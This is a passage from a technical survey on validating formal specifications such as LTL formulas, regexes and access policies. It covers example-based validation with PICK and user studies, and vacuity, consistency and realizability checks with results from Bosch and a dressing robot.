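| Both too weak and too strong | 6.2% |

In nearly every temporal formula that could be repaired by inserting an operator, the missing operator was "always". Many other mistakes needed two changes. For instance, students often wrote that one set was contained in another when they should have written that the two sets overlapped, and no single mutation turns one statement into the other.

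Similarly, if an engineer wrote a wrong formula, its single mutants would usually not include the right one. They might still reveal that something was wrong, because a mutant only has to lead to a trace that the formula gets wrong. The percentages therefore understate how often mutants could expose a mistake. They also seem to count each distinct formula once, so a common mistake counts no more than a rare one. Mistakes did recur, as the 12,459 submissions whose only fault was being too weak had just 1,225 different meanings. Jovanovic and Sullivan recommend designing new operators around these common mistakes.

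In *Finding Common Mistakes In Modelling With Mathematical Formalisms Using LLMs*, Killich, Vehlken and colleagues (2026) gave a language model pairs of wrong and correct student formulas and asked it for general rules that turn one into the other. Software then checked how many pairs each rule explained. For propositional logic, which has no temporal operators, the rules explained 84% of 6,106 pairs. For computation tree logic, a relative of LTL that describes branching futures, they explained only 36% of 7,210 pairs. The most common temporal mistake was again a missing "always", but the rule for it explained only 3% of the pairs. Temporal mistakes seem to be much more varied than propositional ones, so a short list of operators will miss many of them.

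These results all concern students, but language models make some of the same mistakes. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, they often reversed the implication in one requirement, which a mutation operator can easily undo. But they also often formalized only half of another requirement, which said that only the person who started a call could talk and that the others could only listen. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) adds omitted and invented statements to an older list of errors based on 604,000 wrong translations by students. A mutation can delete an invented condition, but it can't restore an omitted one unless the program has information about what to add. For example, if the formula doesn't mention the listeners, rearranging its symbols won't produce a question about them.

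## Do people judge the examples correctly?

In the experiments on ARTEMIS and on Roy and Huang's method, software answered in place of the expert, so every answer was right. Real people misread examples, click the wrong button and change their minds. Prasad and colleagues designed PICK to tolerate some of these mistakes and tested it on people with three formal languages: LTL, regular expressions (patterns that describe sets of strings) and access-control policies (rules for who may do what with which data).

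### Votes instead of vetoes

PICK shows examples in pairs, because psychologists have found that side-by-side contrast helps people notice small differences. The user accepts or rejects each example, or marks it "unsure", which has no effect. When she accepts an example, candidate formulas that allow it get an upvote and those that forbid it get a downvote. When she rejects one, candidates that allow it get a downvote, but those that forbid it get no upvote, because otherwise a formula could win without the user having approved any behaviour it allows.

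Two downvotes eliminate a candidate. To win, a candidate also needs a minimum number of upvotes, which is normally one but was four in the studies.

Suppose the engineer means B, that the valve opens at the step when the pressure is high or at a later step, but rejects the first trace by mistake. The table shows the number of downvotes after each answer.

| Trace | Her answer | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
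| {p} {} {v} {} … | rejects (a mistake) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {p} {v} {} … | accepts | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {p,v} {} {} … | accepts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {} {p} {} … | rejects | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| {p} {} {} {v} {} … | accepts | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

B is the only candidate left, and it has three upvotes. If one downvote were enough, her first answer would have eliminated it.

The right formula gets one downvote for each wrong answer and none for correct answers, so it survives if the engineer makes at most one mistake. If she judges 95% of traces correctly, tolerating one mistake raises the chance of keeping the right formula through eleven answers from 57% to 90%. But tolerating a mistake also means she needs more answers to eliminate the wrong candidates. If she needed 22 answers instead of 11, the chance would fall to 70%.

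Prasad and colleagues tried a threshold of one downvote in their pilot studies. Many participants eliminated every candidate, and raising the threshold to two reduced the share who did so by 27% on average. A threshold of two can't always apply, because some candidates differ on only one example. The regular expressions a* (any number of a's) and a+ (at least one a), for instance, differ only on the empty string. The current version of PICK lowers the threshold in such cases.

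When a user eliminates every candidate formula, she may have misjudged some examples, the language model may not have proposed the right one, or she may not have decided what she wants. PICK can't determine which, but it lists her earlier answers so she can check them for mistakes.

PICK keeps testing the last remaining candidate until that candidate has enough upvotes, using both examples it allows and examples it forbids. PICK can therefore eliminate every candidate, unlike a search that only compares candidates with each other. An engineer who meant "when and only when" might be left with A, and then see a trace in which the valve is open at normal pressure. If she rejected two such traces, A would be eliminated too, but the software might not pick two for her to see.

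### Choosing from a list or judging examples

For regular expressions and for policies, Prasad and colleagues compared three groups of 50 paid crowdworkers, all with some programming experience. One group saw four candidates and could choose one, answer that none was right, or answer that they were unsure. The other two groups judged examples in PICK, and only one of them could see the candidates. Each task came with an English description, such as a time in 24-hour format. Participants were correct if they ended with the right candidate. The dates task had no right candidate, so participants were correct if they ended with none.

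| Task | Chose from list | Judged examples, candidates visible | Judged examples, candidates hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Regular expressions* | | | |
| Words made of a and b | 22% | 60%* | 72%* |
| Times | 62% | 66% | 84%* |
| Dates (no right candidate) | 26% | 70%* | 66%* |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| *Access-control policies* | | | |
| Accounting | 40% | 66%* | 70%* |
| Grading | 46% | 68%* | 66% |
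| Technology | 46% | 60% | 64% |

Averaged over the seven tasks, accuracy was 42% with the list, and 64% and 69% in the two conditions with examples. Accuracy was higher with examples in all 14 comparisons, and significantly higher in eight (asterisks mark p < 0.05 compared with the first column). Given the number of tests, one or two of the weaker results could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is clear.

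The errors in the list group suggest why examples help. In the first task, words had to have at least two letters and a b in every even position. Nineteen people in the group chose a pattern that enforces these rules but wrongly rejects words of odd length. This mistake is hard to see in the pattern, but asking whether "aba" should count makes it easy to notice. In the dates task, 19 people in the group chose a pattern that allows 31 April and forbids 31 January. Experience didn't prevent such errors, as none of the 13 people in the group who regularly used regular expressions got both of these tasks right.

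The variable-names task shows a limit of the method. Names had to start with a letter or an underscore, and one wrong candidate differs from the right one only on names made entirely of underscores. To tell the two apart, a participant has to judge whether a name like "_" or "___" is valid. The description allows such names, but they look odd, and people may well have answered from habit.

The success on dates also calls for some caution. No candidate was right, so participants who answered inconsistently enough to eliminate every candidate were scored as correct. Some of the 70% and 66% who succeeded probably did so this way.

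Seeing the candidates made no detectable difference in any of the seven tasks. The largest gap, 66% against 84% for times, was not significant (p = 0.065), but a test with groups of 50 would usually not detect a difference of ten points. In each of the two regular-expression groups that judged examples, 44 of 50 people said that the list of candidates was or would be useful. The lack of a detectable difference suggests that an engineer who can't read LTL may lose little by working from examples alone.

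The studies show that examples work better than reading formulas. They don't show whether examples work better than a good back-translation, because no group saw plain-language descriptions of the candidates.

### No answer instead of a wrong one

In the policy study, some people judged examples and others chose from a list of candidates. The first group eliminated every candidate two to four times as often as the second group decided that none was right. Prasad and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so they did not test its statistical significance.

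The right policy was always available, so ending with a wrong policy or with none was a failure, but a wrong policy would be harder to notice in practice. The list group's errors were mostly policies that were either too weak or too strong, but not both. Such a policy gives the expected result for most requests, so people may not notice the fault until the wrong person opens a file. A user with no policy left knows that something is wrong. She has to spend time reviewing her answers or rewording the requirement, but she won't hand a faulty policy to a verifier.

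Accuracy is an incomplete measure of a validation method. If two methods each succeed 60% of the time, but every failure of the first ends in a wrong formula while most failures of the second end in no formula, the second is much safer.

### Novices judging traces, trained people writing formulas

Prasad and colleagues asked 50 crowdworkers, who were not assumed to know LTL, to judge traces for three requirements about coloured lights, taken from earlier surveys by Greenman and colleagues. The candidate formulas, which the crowdworkers never saw, were ones that people had written in those surveys, including the correct ones. The crowdworkers' judgments led to the correct formula in 84 of 150 attempts (56%). Prasad and colleagues did not run an LTL group that chose from a list, but people in the two earlier studies had written a correct formula for the same requirements in 104 of 240 attempts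 (43%) and 59 of 134 (44%).

Most of the clear advantage came from one requirement, that red is on in exactly one state, which need not be the first. Many people who write a formula for this forget to forbid red before its final appearance. A novice who sees a trace with red on twice can reject it without knowing any logic. On the other two requirements, the novices did not differ significantly from either earlier group. One of these requirements was "whenever red is on, blue is on then or later", which has the same form as B for the valve. One of its two wrong candidates had the form of D. For this requirement, the data could not rule out that novices did more than ten points worse than the earlier groups.

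The comparison is weaker than a randomized one because the groups differed in more than the method. The earlier participants had to write a formula from scratch, while PICK's candidates always included the right one. For the requirement with three candidates, picking one at random would succeed a third of the time. The groups also differed in pay, motivation and background, and Prasad and colleagues had slightly reworded the requirements. Randomly assigning people from one pool to write formulas, choose from a list or judge traces would have tended to even out such differences.

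Some of the "trained" people also had little training. In the later of the two studies, Greenman and colleagues describe the people who took the surveys on ordinary LTL as novices. The 134 answers appear to come from 31 students who had not yet had a lecture on LTL and 24 who had just had one, since these groups would have given exactly that many. The result still supports using examples, because people who can't read or write LTL could often pick out the right formula, but it is weaker evidence that they outperform experts.

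### Which examples help people notice a fault?

PICK chooses examples that separate candidates, while other researchers have used the modelling language Alloy to study which examples help people understand a single specification. Alloy's model finder searches for situations that satisfy a specification or violate a claim about it, but its choice among them is arbitrary. A popular idea is to show minimal examples, from which nothing can be removed, which is similar to choosing the shortest distinguishing trace.

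In *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output*, Danas, Nelson and colleagues (2017) tested this on students who had specified a program for freeing unused computer memory. The program's method fails when pieces of memory refer to each other in a cycle. The students saw counterexamples containing cycles and had to write a rule that would forbid them all.

| | Minimal examples | Maximal examples |
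|---|---|---|
| Started | 35 | 25 |
| Switched back to ordinary output | 28 | 10 |
| Forbade all cycles | 3 | 2 |
| Forbade only pieces that refer to themselves | 3 | 5 |
| Proposed something irrelevant | 1 | 8 |

Too few students remained to rank the two kinds of example, but neither did well. The minimal examples showed a piece of memory that referred to itself, and some students mistook this special case for the whole problem. The maximal examples contained longer cycles, but also self-references, which stood out more in the diagram. *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research*, an earlier set of crowdsourced studies, also found that minimal counterexamples helped in some cases and hurt in others.

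The shortest example is not always the most informative. An engineer can easily accept or reject {p} {v}, the shortest trace that separates A from B. But if she uses it to work out what B means, she may conclude that B allows a delay of only one step, when it allows any delay. A second trace with a longer delay would prevent this mistake.

Model finders also usually show only situations that the specification allows. These can expose a specification that is too weak, but one that is too strong forbids situations it should allow. Dyer, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output*, tested whether people benefit from seeing forbidden situations, which they call negative examples. Crowdworkers studied 12 labelled examples of a hidden set of rules and then judged whether eight new ones obeyed the rules. One set of rules said that exactly two members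 of a family of blobs must cook, and that if a blob with a child cooks, the child must cook too. Each negative example broke exactly one rule, because examples that break several at once are often nonsensical.

| Rules | Only allowed examples | Every third example negative |
|---|---|---|
| Blobs cooking | 69% | 84% |
| Blobs singing | 69% | 77% |
| Space travel | 72% | 76% |

The percentages are average scores on the first attempt. Only the first difference was significant, with about 30 people per group. Showing several allowed examples on one screen, instead of one at a time, made no difference.

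The cooking and singing rules were logically identical and differed only in their names, with "is a parent of" in place of "sings to". Yet on one question, the share of correct answers differed by 50 percentage points in one group. People may find it obvious that nobody can be their own ancestor but have no such expectation about singing. This suggests that an engineer will judge a trace that mentions a valve differently from the same trace written with p and v. Familiar names should help her when her intent follows common sense, but may mislead her when it doesn't.

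Dyer and colleagues also asked six students with Alloy experience to think aloud. Those who saw allowed and forbidden examples together assumed that each group illustrated a single rule. When a group didn't, they became frustrated or guessed at rules that weren't there. PICK's pairs carry the same risk, because the software chooses them to distinguish between candidates and doesn't ensure they differ in only one way.

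These participants had to discover somebody else's rules, while an engineer validating a formula already has some idea of what she wants. The studies are therefore better evidence of how people learn from examples than of how well they judge them.

### Why accuracy stays near 60%

In the regular-expression and policy studies, 12 of the 14 accuracy figures for people who judged examples were between 58% and 70%. People can get scores like these while misjudging far fewer than a third of the examples, because mistakes can add up over a series of answers. In the LTL study, people who reached the right formula needed a median of 8 answers with three candidates, 16 with seven and 14 with nine. Someone who judged 90% of traces correctly, with independent mistakes, would have only a 58% chance of making at most one mistake in 14 answers.

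Tolerating mistakes means asking users for more answers. If every example split the candidates evenly and every answer were right, three, seven and nine candidates would take at most two, three and four answers. PICK's users needed about four times as many, partly because of the four required upvotes. Stricter thresholds would guard against more mistakes, but the extra answers could tire users and lead them to make more. Danas and colleagues cite research in which crowdworkers became inattentive after about five minutes, and the LTL and policy studies took about 30 minutes. Prasad and colleagues did not analyse completion times, since crowdworkers may do other things during a study, so it is unclear how much fatigue contributed to the mistakes.

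Complicated examples also cause errors. When Dyer and colleagues tried a larger set of rules about a town with homes, schools, banks, roads and bike paths, only 48 of 74 crowdworkers finished. The 29 whose answers showed some engagement scored 45% on the first attempt, no better than guessing. Even explicit rules can be hard to apply. Danas and colleagues taught 320 crowdworkers a short list of rules in English, one at a time, and had them judge which examples obeyed the rules so far. Many of the bad examples broke only the newest rule. About 40% of the workers did too poorly for their later answers to count.

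PICK's traces were easier to judge because two or three states were enough to separate even the longer formulas. Time limits could make traces much longer. One requirement for the robot that helps people dress had a 30-second limit. If the controller samples ten times per second, a trace that tests that limit has about 300 steps, and the engineer would need a diagram that compresses the stretches where nothing happens.

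Votes protect against occasional slips but not against a mistake that a person makes every time. If the engineer misreads the diagram, or takes "shall open" to mean something she would not want on reflection, she will soon give the right formula its second downvote. Presentation can cause such errors. In one survey by Greenman and colleagues, where traces were written as rows of letters, 13 answers showed clear signs that the notation had confused people. In the study by Dyer and colleagues, 30 of 224 people who saw the singing blobs inferred rules from where the blobs happened to be on the screen.

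Experts may do better than these crowdworkers, who had to judge whether examples matched a description written by somebody else. An engineer judges examples against her own intent and has more reason to take care. PICK lets her demand more evidence before it eliminates or selects a formula, and she can mark a trace as "unsure" when she has never considered the case. In the studies, the researchers had fixed the answer to every example in advance, so being undecided could only mean that a participant had failed to find it.

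## What can be caught without asking the expert anything?

An expert can judge only so many examples and will get some wrong, so it makes sense to have software look first for faults that don't depend on what the expert meant. A formula may be vacuous, meaning that it holds only because the situation it describes never arises, or that part of it has no effect. Formulas may also be faulty in combination, because no behaviour satisfies them all, or because some behaviour does but no controller could guarantee it.

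### Formulas that hold for the wrong reason

Suppose a verifier proves that a plant satisfies candidate D, p → F v. Most plants start at normal pressure, so p is false at the first step and D is true whatever the valve does afterwards. The proof then gives no information about the valve.

Beer and colleagues, working at IBM, published a way to detect this in 1997. In their definition, which *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) restates, a formula φ is vacuous in one of its parts, ψ, if replacing ψ with any other formula makes no difference to whether the system satisfies φ. There are infinitely many replacements to try, but Kupferman and Vardi later showed that one is enough if ψ occurs only once in φ. The check has four steps:

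1. Verify that the system satisfies φ.
2. Work out whether φ becomes easier or harder to satisfy when ψ is true more often.
3. Replace ψ with "false" if φ becomes easier, and with "true" if it becomes harder. This gives the most demanding version of φ that any replacement can produce.
4. Verify that version. If the system satisfies it, the system would satisfy every other version too, so ψ has no effect. If not, the verifier returns a trace in which ψ matters.

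Here is what the check does to two of the valve candidates.

| Formula | Replacement | Most demanding version | What it means if the system satisfies this version |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, p → F v | v by "false" | ¬p | The pressure is never high at the first step. |
| B, G(p → F v) | v by "false" | G ¬p | The pressure is never high at all. |
| B, G(p → F v) | p by "true" | G F v | The valve keeps opening, whatever the pressure is. |

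The row for D matters most because people often leave out the G. If a tool reports that D holds only because the pressure is normal at start-up, an engineer will probably realize that the formula should cover later steps too. If the valve in the system under test is always open, the last row would reveal that, which comparing the four candidates can't do.

Beer and colleagues reported that when IBM first verified a new hardware design, typically about 20% of formulas passed vacuously, and that these passes always revealed a real problem in the design, the formula or the assumptions about the environment. The 20% figure comes from their experience, not a controlled study, and could be quite different for formulas that language models write today.

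The simple check can give the wrong answer when a part occurs more than once in a formula. For example, G v ∨ G ¬v means that the valve never moves. Replacing both occurrences of v with "true" gives a formula that always holds, and so does replacing them with "false", so v appears to have no effect under the simple check. A stricter method replaces v with a new variable that can change freely from step to step, which shows that v does affect the formula. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* notes that for LTL this method is in the same complexity class as ordinary verification.

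A formula can also be vacuous before anyone has built a system, which is the subject of *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*. One way to detect this is to use a solver to check whether the formula keeps its meaning when one part is replaced with whatever makes the formula hardest to satisfy. Greenman and colleagues found people writing (G g) U (G ¬g) for "green is on for a while, then off for good". Replacing G g with "false" doesn't change the meaning, because both versions say that green is never on. The check can therefore show the writer that G g has no effect.

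One requirement can also make another vacuous. If someone adds "the pressure shall never exceed the limit", G ¬p, then A, B, C and D are trivially satisfied. The new requirement may be right, in which case the engineer can delete the others, but it may also be a mistake that leaves a safety rule with no effect.

### Sets that no behaviour satisfies

A program can check whether a set of formulas is consistent by joining them with "and" and using a solver to look for a trace that satisfies the result. This check is useful even for a single formula. It would catch G(b ∧ X ¬b), which people have written to describe a blue light that alternates, and the researcher's formula that required red to be on and off at the same step.

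When no trace exists, the engineer needs to know which formulas cause the conflict. A simple method is to remove one formula at a time and check the rest with the solver. If the rest are still inconsistent, the program leaves that formula out. Otherwise, it puts the formula back. After the program has tried every formula once, the remaining formulas form a minimal conflicting set (also called an unsatisfiable core), in which every member is necessary for the conflict.

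Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, add a consistency check to a tool that formalizes requirements with small language models. They tried it on three requirements:

| Requirement | Formalization |
|---|---|
| Every request must be granted. | G(request → F granted) |
| Requests will not be granted. | G ¬granted |
| Some request will be made. | F request |

The solver found them inconsistent. All three belong to the minimal conflicting set, since any two can hold together. Without the last one, for example, a system that never receives a request satisfies the other two. The set would then be consistent, but the first requirement would be vacuous, so it is best to run both checks.

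Andresel and colleagues then reworded the second requirement in five ways. For "no request shall be granted" and "requests shall not be granted", the model wrote G ¬request, which forbids requests instead of grants. The set was still inconsistent, but now because G ¬request directly contradicts F request. An engineer would learn nothing about this mistake from the verdict alone, but if she saw the conflicting formulas, she could ask why a rule against granting requests conflicts with a request being made.

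For two other rewordings, one version of the tool translated each requirement correctly but joined the formulas with "or" instead of "and". The combined formula is satisfiable, so the check would miss the conflict. Ordinary code could join the formulas and avoid this error. The experiment used only three requirements and a few rewordings, so it shows that a consistency check can expose translation errors but not how often it does.

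### A game against the environment

A consistent set may still be impossible to implement, because the satisfying trace may depend on inputs the system doesn't control. Suppose we add the requirement "During maintenance, the valve shall stay shut." Let m stand for "maintenance is under way". The formula is then G(m → ¬v).

The trace {p,v} {m} {} {} … satisfies the maintenance rule together with A or with B, so both pairs are consistent. But the controller doesn't decide when the pressure rises or when maintenance takes place. *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Mavridou, Katis and colleagues, 2021) describes realizability checking as determining whether some implementation always complies with the requirements, whatever its environment does.

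This amounts to a game in which, at each step, the environment chooses the inputs, p and m, and then the system chooses the output, v. The system wins if the resulting trace satisfies every formula. The requirements are realizable if the system has a strategy that uses only what has happened so far and wins against every possible environment. The order of moves matters because a controller that had to set the valve before reading the pressure could guarantee A only by keeping the valve open all the time.

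If the environment makes p and m true together, A requires the valve to be open and the maintenance rule requires it to be shut, so a single step is enough to make the system violate one of them. If the environment instead raises the pressure once and keeps maintenance on forever, the valve can never open. The system then never does what B requires, although it doesn't break B at any particular step.

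If we now assume that maintenance is off infinitely often (G F ¬m), the system has to win only against environments that satisfy this assumption. With B, it wins by waiting for the next step without maintenance and opening the valve then. With A, it still loses, because the environment can raise p and m together once and leave maintenance off from then on.

| Candidate, with the maintenance rule | Consistent? | Realizable? | Realizable if maintenance is off infinitely often? |
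|---|---|---|---|
| A, open at the same step | yes | no | no |
| B, open then or later | yes | no | yes |
| C, open at the next step | yes | no | no |
| D, like B but only for the first step | yes | no | yes |

The conflict raises the question of whether the valve may wait until maintenance ends if the pressure rises during maintenance. If the engineer says it may, A and C are too strong. Otherwise, the maintenance rule needs an exception, such as G((m ∧ ¬p) → ¬v), which is realizable together with A. She might also answer that high pressure and maintenance never coincide at her plant. Adding that as an assumption, G ¬(p ∧ m), makes A realizable without changing either requirement.

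Even if the valve may wait to open, "infinitely often" puts no limit on how long. Maintenance could last ten years and still satisfy the assumption. If the expert can promise that maintenance never lasts more than k steps in a row, the system can guarantee that the valve opens within k steps, and she can judge whether that is soon enough.

For formulas like A, which a finite trace can violate, a program solves the game by working backwards. It marks every situation in which the environment has a move that leaves the system no permitted reply. It then marks every situation from which the environment can force the game into a marked one, and repeats this step until it finds no more to mark. The requirements are realizable if the starting situation is unmarked. For formulas like B, the program must also check that the system can keep meeting its outstanding obligations. For LTL in general, the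 computation required can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, which is why many tools accept only part of the language.

### From a conflict to a question

When a set of requirements is unrealizable, tools can extract a minimal conflicting subset, much as they do for inconsistent requirements. *Spectra* (2019) describes a tool that highlights such a subset in the engineer's text editor. The tool can also compute a counter-strategy, a plan by which the environment forces any system to violate the requirements, and let the engineer play against it.

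A specification can contain several conflicts at once. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) gives an example with the same form as the valve example. Two clients must each eventually get a grant after a request, but the system may not grant anything while an input *a* is off. Each client's requirement conflicts with the rule about *a*, so repairing one conflict leaves the other. Assuming that *a* is on infinitely often would remove both.

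People can easily misidentify why a set of requirements is unrealizable. Researchers had blamed two requirements that set different flow rates for an infusion pump. FRET, the NASA tool for structured English, showed that a pump could satisfy both by never entering the modes in which they conflicted. It found eight minimal conflicts, at least one of which combined those two requirements with a third that forced the pump into such a mode.

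Some conflicts arise only in rare circumstances that are hard for a reviewer to imagine. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) presents a tool for checking the social, legal and ethical rules that a system must follow. For each conflict, the tool highlighted two or three environmental measurements, out of 20 to 33, that had to take particular values for the conflict to occur. The people responsible for the rules used this information to understand and debug them.

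Adding an assumption is often the easiest way to remove a conflict, but it can also easily hide one. If we assume that the pressure is never high, every valve candidate is realizable with the maintenance rule, but also vacuous. *FCP* (Shashank, 2026) describes a similar case. The specification of a hardware queue said that the producer shall not push data while the queue is full, and a language model formalized this rule as an assumption. The assumption was fine by itself, since a producer can always refrain from pushing, but a vacuity check proved that two of the model's formulas no longer had any effect.

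Letting a language model resolve conflicts by itself is also risky. Andresel and colleagues' tool sends conflicting formulas back to the model, which tries to repair them. That is reasonable if the model mistranslated something, but if the requirements themselves conflict, the expert should decide how to resolve them. In one of Shashank's examples, a shop wanted free shipping from $50 and a total charge that never fell when a customer added items. With shipping, a $49.99 cart cost $54.98, while a $50.00 cart cost $50.00. Three language models noticed the conflict, but each resolved it differently and wrote code that passed its own tests. Shashank's tool, which found nine of ten planted conflicts before any code was written, asks the author which rule should take priority.

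### Results from a dressing robot

Chakraborty and colleagues ran FRET's realizability checker on their requirements for the robot that helps people dress, which they had reduced to 117 distinct formalizations. An expert on the robot and an expert on FRET had already reviewed each formalization. The checker divides requirements into groups that it can analyse separately, and the team ran it on one category at a time.

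| Category | Formalizations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and risk | 42 | four groups unrealizable, two timeouts, one crash |
| Communication and decision support | 35 | problems at the first step, and conflicts between requirements |
| Capabilities and authority | 20 | three problems at the first step, several timeouts |
| Control and coordination | 10 | several problems at the first step |
| Information sharing | 9 | no problems |
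| Performance monitoring | 1 | no problems |

Most of the problems arose at the first step because the requirements didn't describe the robot's initial state well enough. Chakraborty and colleagues left this for later work. The checks could not find conflicts between requirements in different categories, and they may also have missed some within a category because of timeouts.

The conflicts in the communication category concerned spoken commands. One formula required the robot to confirm a command immediately whenever there was ambiguity or risk. Two others required it to use several modes of communication before confirming, if the speech was incomplete or the background noise was too loud. If both situations arose together, the robot had to confirm at once and also do something else first. (These two requirements allowed a small probability of failure, which the checker ignores, so it analysed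 stricter versions of them.)

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed changing the first formula so that, when there is ambiguity or risk, the robot must use several modes before it confirms. They ran the check again but did not report the outcome. Even if the change removed the conflict, the new formula means something different. FRET's "before" doesn't require the later event to happen, so a robot that never confirms a risky command would satisfy the new formula. A realizability checker can't detect this, because weakening a requirement never makes a set of requirements harder to realize.

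A much simpler check is to look for identical formulas. One requirement in the project was that the robot listen for speech while giving audio feedback, and another was that it stop the feedback when the user spoke. Both were given the same formula, which covered stopping but not listening. When two requirements with different meanings have the same formula, at least one translation has probably lost something.

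### Results from Bosch

The largest results come from Hanfor, the tool in which engineers write requirements in the pattern language HanforPL. Langenfeld, Dietsch and colleagues (2019) developed an analyser for Hanfor in *Scalable Analysis of Real-Time Requirements*. It checks vacuity, consistency and what they call real-time consistency, a property between consistency and realizability.

A set of requirements is real-time inconsistent if the system can reach a point where it has not yet broken any requirement but cannot continue without breaking one. For example, suppose a valve must open within 5 seconds after the pressure rises, and must stay shut for at least 2 seconds after a maintenance request. The pressure rises, and the controller waits, as the requirements allow. If a maintenance request arrives 4 seconds later, the valve must open within one second but also stay shut for at least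 two.

A set of requirements with a dead end may still be realizable, because a careful controller can sometimes avoid the dead end. Langenfeld and colleagues report dead ends anyway, because different parts of a program might implement the two requirements, and the valve's position would then depend on which part ran last. However, their check would pass A with the maintenance rule, because it lets inputs as well as outputs take whatever values avoid a conflict, and the two requirements don't conflict if high pressure never occurs during maintenance.

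The analyser checked ten sets of requirements from Bosch, each for one automotive device. The sets ranged from 26 to 701 requirements and contained 1,833 in total. The analyser found 300 real-time inconsistencies and nine vacuous requirements, taking between 48 seconds and just over four hours per set. The findings were unevenly spread. One device with 100 requirements had 109 inconsistencies, while the device with 701 had no inconsistencies and one vacuous requirement.

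Bosch classified 100 of these results as major issues, although people had reviewed the requirements by hand several times. Bosch had not yet classified the remaining results, which came from requirements that newer ones had already replaced. Of all the project's findings, including typos and duplicates, nearly 70% led to a correction of the requirements and the rest to a correction of the formalization. So these checks catch misformalizations as well as faults in the original requirements.

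The analyser may have missed some conflicts. To save time, it examined timed requirements only in pairs, together with all the untimed ones, so it could not find a dead end that arises only when three timed requirements are combined. Nineteen checks also ran out of time.

Hauff, Henkel and colleagues report in *Hanfor* that by 2025 the Hanfor team had used the tool in 41 projects, with more than 10,000 formalizations. The team has added quick checks that compare the values in formulas with each variable's permitted range. In one example, a speed could be anything from 0 to 100, and the formulas covered speeds below and above 30 but not exactly 30. In another, a formula required a speed above 100 because its writer had chosen the wrong comparison symbol. Both are small slips like writing "pressure > 8" for "pressure ≥ 8", and the tool found them without any information about what anyone had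 meant. A person still has to decide whether each finding is a fault in the requirements, a fault in the formalization or a false alarm.

### Why a wrong set can pass

These checks compare formulas with one another or with a system, not with the expert's intent. A set of formulas can therefore be consistent, realizable and free of vacuity even if every formula is wrong. Suppose someone confuses open with shut and writes ¬v for v throughout. B becomes G(p → F ¬v), and the maintenance rule becomes G(m → v). The valve now has to shut after the pressure rises and stay open during maintenance. Yet every check that uses only the formulas gives the same result as before, because any trace or strategy that works for the original set works for the new one with the valve's positions swapped.

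The checks are also better at finding formulas that are too strong than ones that are too weak, because weakening a formula can remove a conflict but never create one. If the expert meant A, a formalizer who mistakenly wrote the weaker B would get a better result from the realizability checker than one who correctly wrote A. Vacuity checks catch some formulas that are too weak, but only when the weakness leaves part of a formula with no effect.

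Automatic checks miss many errors. Shashank had language models write 98 formalizations of hardware requirements. All were well formed and passed automatic checks for suspicious code, but only 44 were equivalent to the intended meaning. The others differed in timing, conditions or how they resolved conflicts.

Shashank's tool also looks for missing requirements by searching for two permitted behaviours with the same history and current inputs but different outputs. For the valve, it could find a step with normal pressure and no maintenance at which the valve may be either open or shut. This raises the question of whether the valve should be allowed to be open at normal pressure. Requirements often leave such choices open on purpose, so the author can declare which outputs don't matter, and the tool doesn't report differences in those.

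## What does testing a specification against known behaviour reveal?

The formulas with "open" and "shut" swapped passed every check that uses only the formulas, but one record of routine maintenance would expose the error. In that record, the valve correctly stayed shut, which the swapped rule G(m → v) forbids. The record helps because someone already knows the behaviour in it was right. With enough examples of right and wrong behaviour, an engineer can test a specification much as programmers test a program.

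### Right and wrong answers

Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IronSpec*, give a postcondition for sorting a list of numbers that requires only that no element of the output be larger than the next. They say newcomers to verification often make this mistake. An empty list satisfies the postcondition because it has no elements to be out of order, so a program that discards its input and returns an empty list would pass verification.

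The table shows which outputs four possible postconditions accept when the input is [3,1,3]. Only [1,3,3] is right.

| The output must be | [1,3,3] | [] | [1,3] | [3,1,3] | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in order | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects | too weak |
| in order, with the same values as the input | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects | too weak |
| in order, with the same values, each as often as in the input | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects | no fault found |
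| in order, and identical to the input | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects | too strong |

A postcondition is too weak if it accepts a wrong output and too strong if it rejects a right one. The tester has to choose inputs carefully, because some inputs don't expose the error. For example, a postcondition for sorting that wrongly requires the output to be identical to the input would pass every test on [1,3,3], which is already in order.

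### Proving a test instead of running it

A computer can evaluate these postconditions directly because they involve only short lists. Other specifications make claims about every integer, or about every state a network of computers could reach, and may be impossible to run. A verifier can still try to prove that such a specification accepts or rejects a particular behaviour.

Lahiri (2024) tests contracts this way. For the contract about elements that two arrays share, if the arrays are [1,2] and [2,3], the verifier should be able to prove that the contract accepts [2] and rejects []. It can't prove the rejection, because the contract wrongly accepts []. Lahiri creates wrong outputs by altering right ones, so the method doesn't need a program.

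Goldweber and colleagues developed a similar method called SpecTesting Proofs. To test the weak sorting postcondition, they ask the verifier to prove that it rejects the output [42,500] for the input [42,1,500]. The proof fails, which might mean that the postcondition accepts the output, or only that the verifier couldn't find a proof. They therefore ask it to prove the opposite, that the postcondition accepts the output. This succeeds, which shows that the postcondition is too weak. If both attempts fail, the tester has to give the verifier hints. Of 70 such proofs for small specifications, 21 needed hints, averaging 1.7 lines each.

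A proof can also cover a whole range of values at once, which an ordinary test can't.

### Ten bugs in verified systems

Goldweber and colleagues tried their methods on 14 specifications, six of them from real open-source systems that other people had already verified. They found ten bugs, at least one in each of the six systems, and the systems' authors confirmed them all. SpecTesting Proofs confirmed every bug, but the first hints came from three techniques.

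| Source of the first hint | Bugs | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic sanity checker | 5 | a logic solver (2), Amazon's encryption library (2), a specification of Ethereum (1) |
| SpecTesting Proofs | 3 | QBFT, a protocol for agreeing on the next block of a blockchain |
| Mutating the specification | 2 | an Ethereum validator, a file server |

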